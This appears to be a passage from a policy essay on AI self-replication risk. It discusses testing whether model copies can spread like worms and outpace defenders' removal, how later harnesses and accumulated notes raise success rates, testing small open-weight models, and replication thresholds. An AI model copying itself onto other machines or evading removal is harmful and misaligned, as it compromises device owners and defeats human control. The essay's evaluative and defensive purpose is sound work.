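A better test would return to the distinctions in Anthropic's 2023 scale. Evaluators would check whether a population of copies could keep growing while defenders removed them at a set rate, and whether it could continue without a central server. They would also include machines with no usable weakness. This would come much closer to measuring loss of control, although the result would depend heavily on the removal rate the evaluators chose. The test could also include Rana and Singh's proposal to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve.

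### Testing the harness with the model

Company policies already take a model's surroundings into account. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testers to draw out a model's abilities with the best methods they knew, including scaffolding, another word for a harness. OpenAI uses the best scaffolds available and regards any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also train the model further before testing, as an attacker could.

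An assessment result goes out of date because people improve harnesses after a model's release, and copies may accumulate notes that no tester had. Suppose a model on its own installs a copy in 45 per cent of attempts, and a policy sets its limit at 60 per cent. The model passes its assessment in March. By June, someone has added notes like those Zhou and Freeman's copies built up, and the combination succeeds 84 per cent of the time.

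A company can respond to this by retesting its hosted models and restricting them if necessary. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which could include such tests. Later tests of an open-weight model can still be used to warn people, but the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer should therefore leave a wide safety margin when it first assesses the model, and test it with the tools and notes it expects others to have a year later.

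### Testing small open-weight models

Someone also has to test models that fall below the legal triggers. Small models are cheap to run, so government institutes such as AISI could afford to test the most widely downloaded ones. They wouldn't need to test every model, because if the best few at a given size all fail the full sequence, weaker ones are unlikely to succeed. However, the surprising results of Palisade's smallest Qwen model are a reason to test more than one.

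Holding back a model that failed a test would rarely prevent the danger, because another developer might release a similar one within months. But the result would still help people who can act on it. For example, if a small model completed Zhou and Freeman's eight-device sequence by itself, internet providers would have good reason to start looking for infected devices. Institutes would have to publish the result without the harness that produced it, as the Toronto team tried to do.

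*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. That is largely true while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Once its weights are public, someone else can turn it into a worm, however carefully it was trained. For open-weight models, the decision to release matters more than anything the developer can do afterwards.

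### Defences outside the laboratories

Device makers, internet providers and emergency teams can reduce the danger without knowing which model a program uses. Secure passwords and automatic updates lower *p*, dividing up networks lowers *c*, and finding infected devices raises *m*. These measures also work against ordinary worms, so they are worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

The evidence from worms supports prevention over cleanup, since better Windows updates and email filters seem to have done far more against worms than the national programmes for removing Conficker. A rule that makes new devices secure doesn't need owners to do anything, which helps when they never think about their TV boxes.

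However, such a rule would take effect slowly. If owners replaced a fifth of their devices each year, the number of old, insecure ones would take about three years to halve, whereas Zhou and Freeman's forecast is in months. In the meantime, faster responses would help more. Hugging Face, PyPI and the researcher who found WannaCry's kill switch all acted within hours or days, because they were watching and had the authority or means to intervene. Nobody has a comparable role for household devices worldwide, although internet providers could take it on for their own customers.

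### The case for leaving thresholds alone

There is a good argument that AI companies should not add a replication threshold. An AI worm has to break into computers, so a cybersecurity threshold may already cover the dangerous part. A model that can write elite exploits would make worms much more destructive whether or not it could copy itself, while a model that can copy itself but can't get into other people's machines poses little danger. OpenAI's High and Critical levels address hacking ability directly. A separate threshold for copying might make companies spend time on a less important skill.

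This argument is persuasive when applied to OpenAI's policy, but less so for Anthropic's, which currently has no cybersecurity threshold. It is also more persuasive for worms like WannaCry than for worms like Mirai, because a program that spreads through old weaknesses on neglected devices doesn't need the abilities described in OpenAI's Critical level, and may not need those in the High level either.

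Adding thresholds would also add difficult judgements. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's update log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its automated research thresholds, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Replication would be at least as hard to judge, because the outcome depends on defenders as well as the model. A company that is unsure may add costly safeguards for little benefit, or decide that an ambiguous result is good enough.

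A more serious objection is that no single company controls open weights. If Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted a strict replication threshold, anyone could still build a worm on another developer's model. The threshold would burden the two companies but hardly reduce the danger from small models.

But this objection applies to a threshold that only restricts the company that adopts it. A threshold can also commit a company to help others by publishing its results, warning device makers and helping defenders prepare. Anthropic's 2023 policy mainly protected its own models, which would do little here. A company could commit to regularly testing the best small open-weight models, including other companies' models, and warning internet providers when one crosses the threshold. This would be cheaper than most safeguards and wouldn't depend on competitors agreeing to it.
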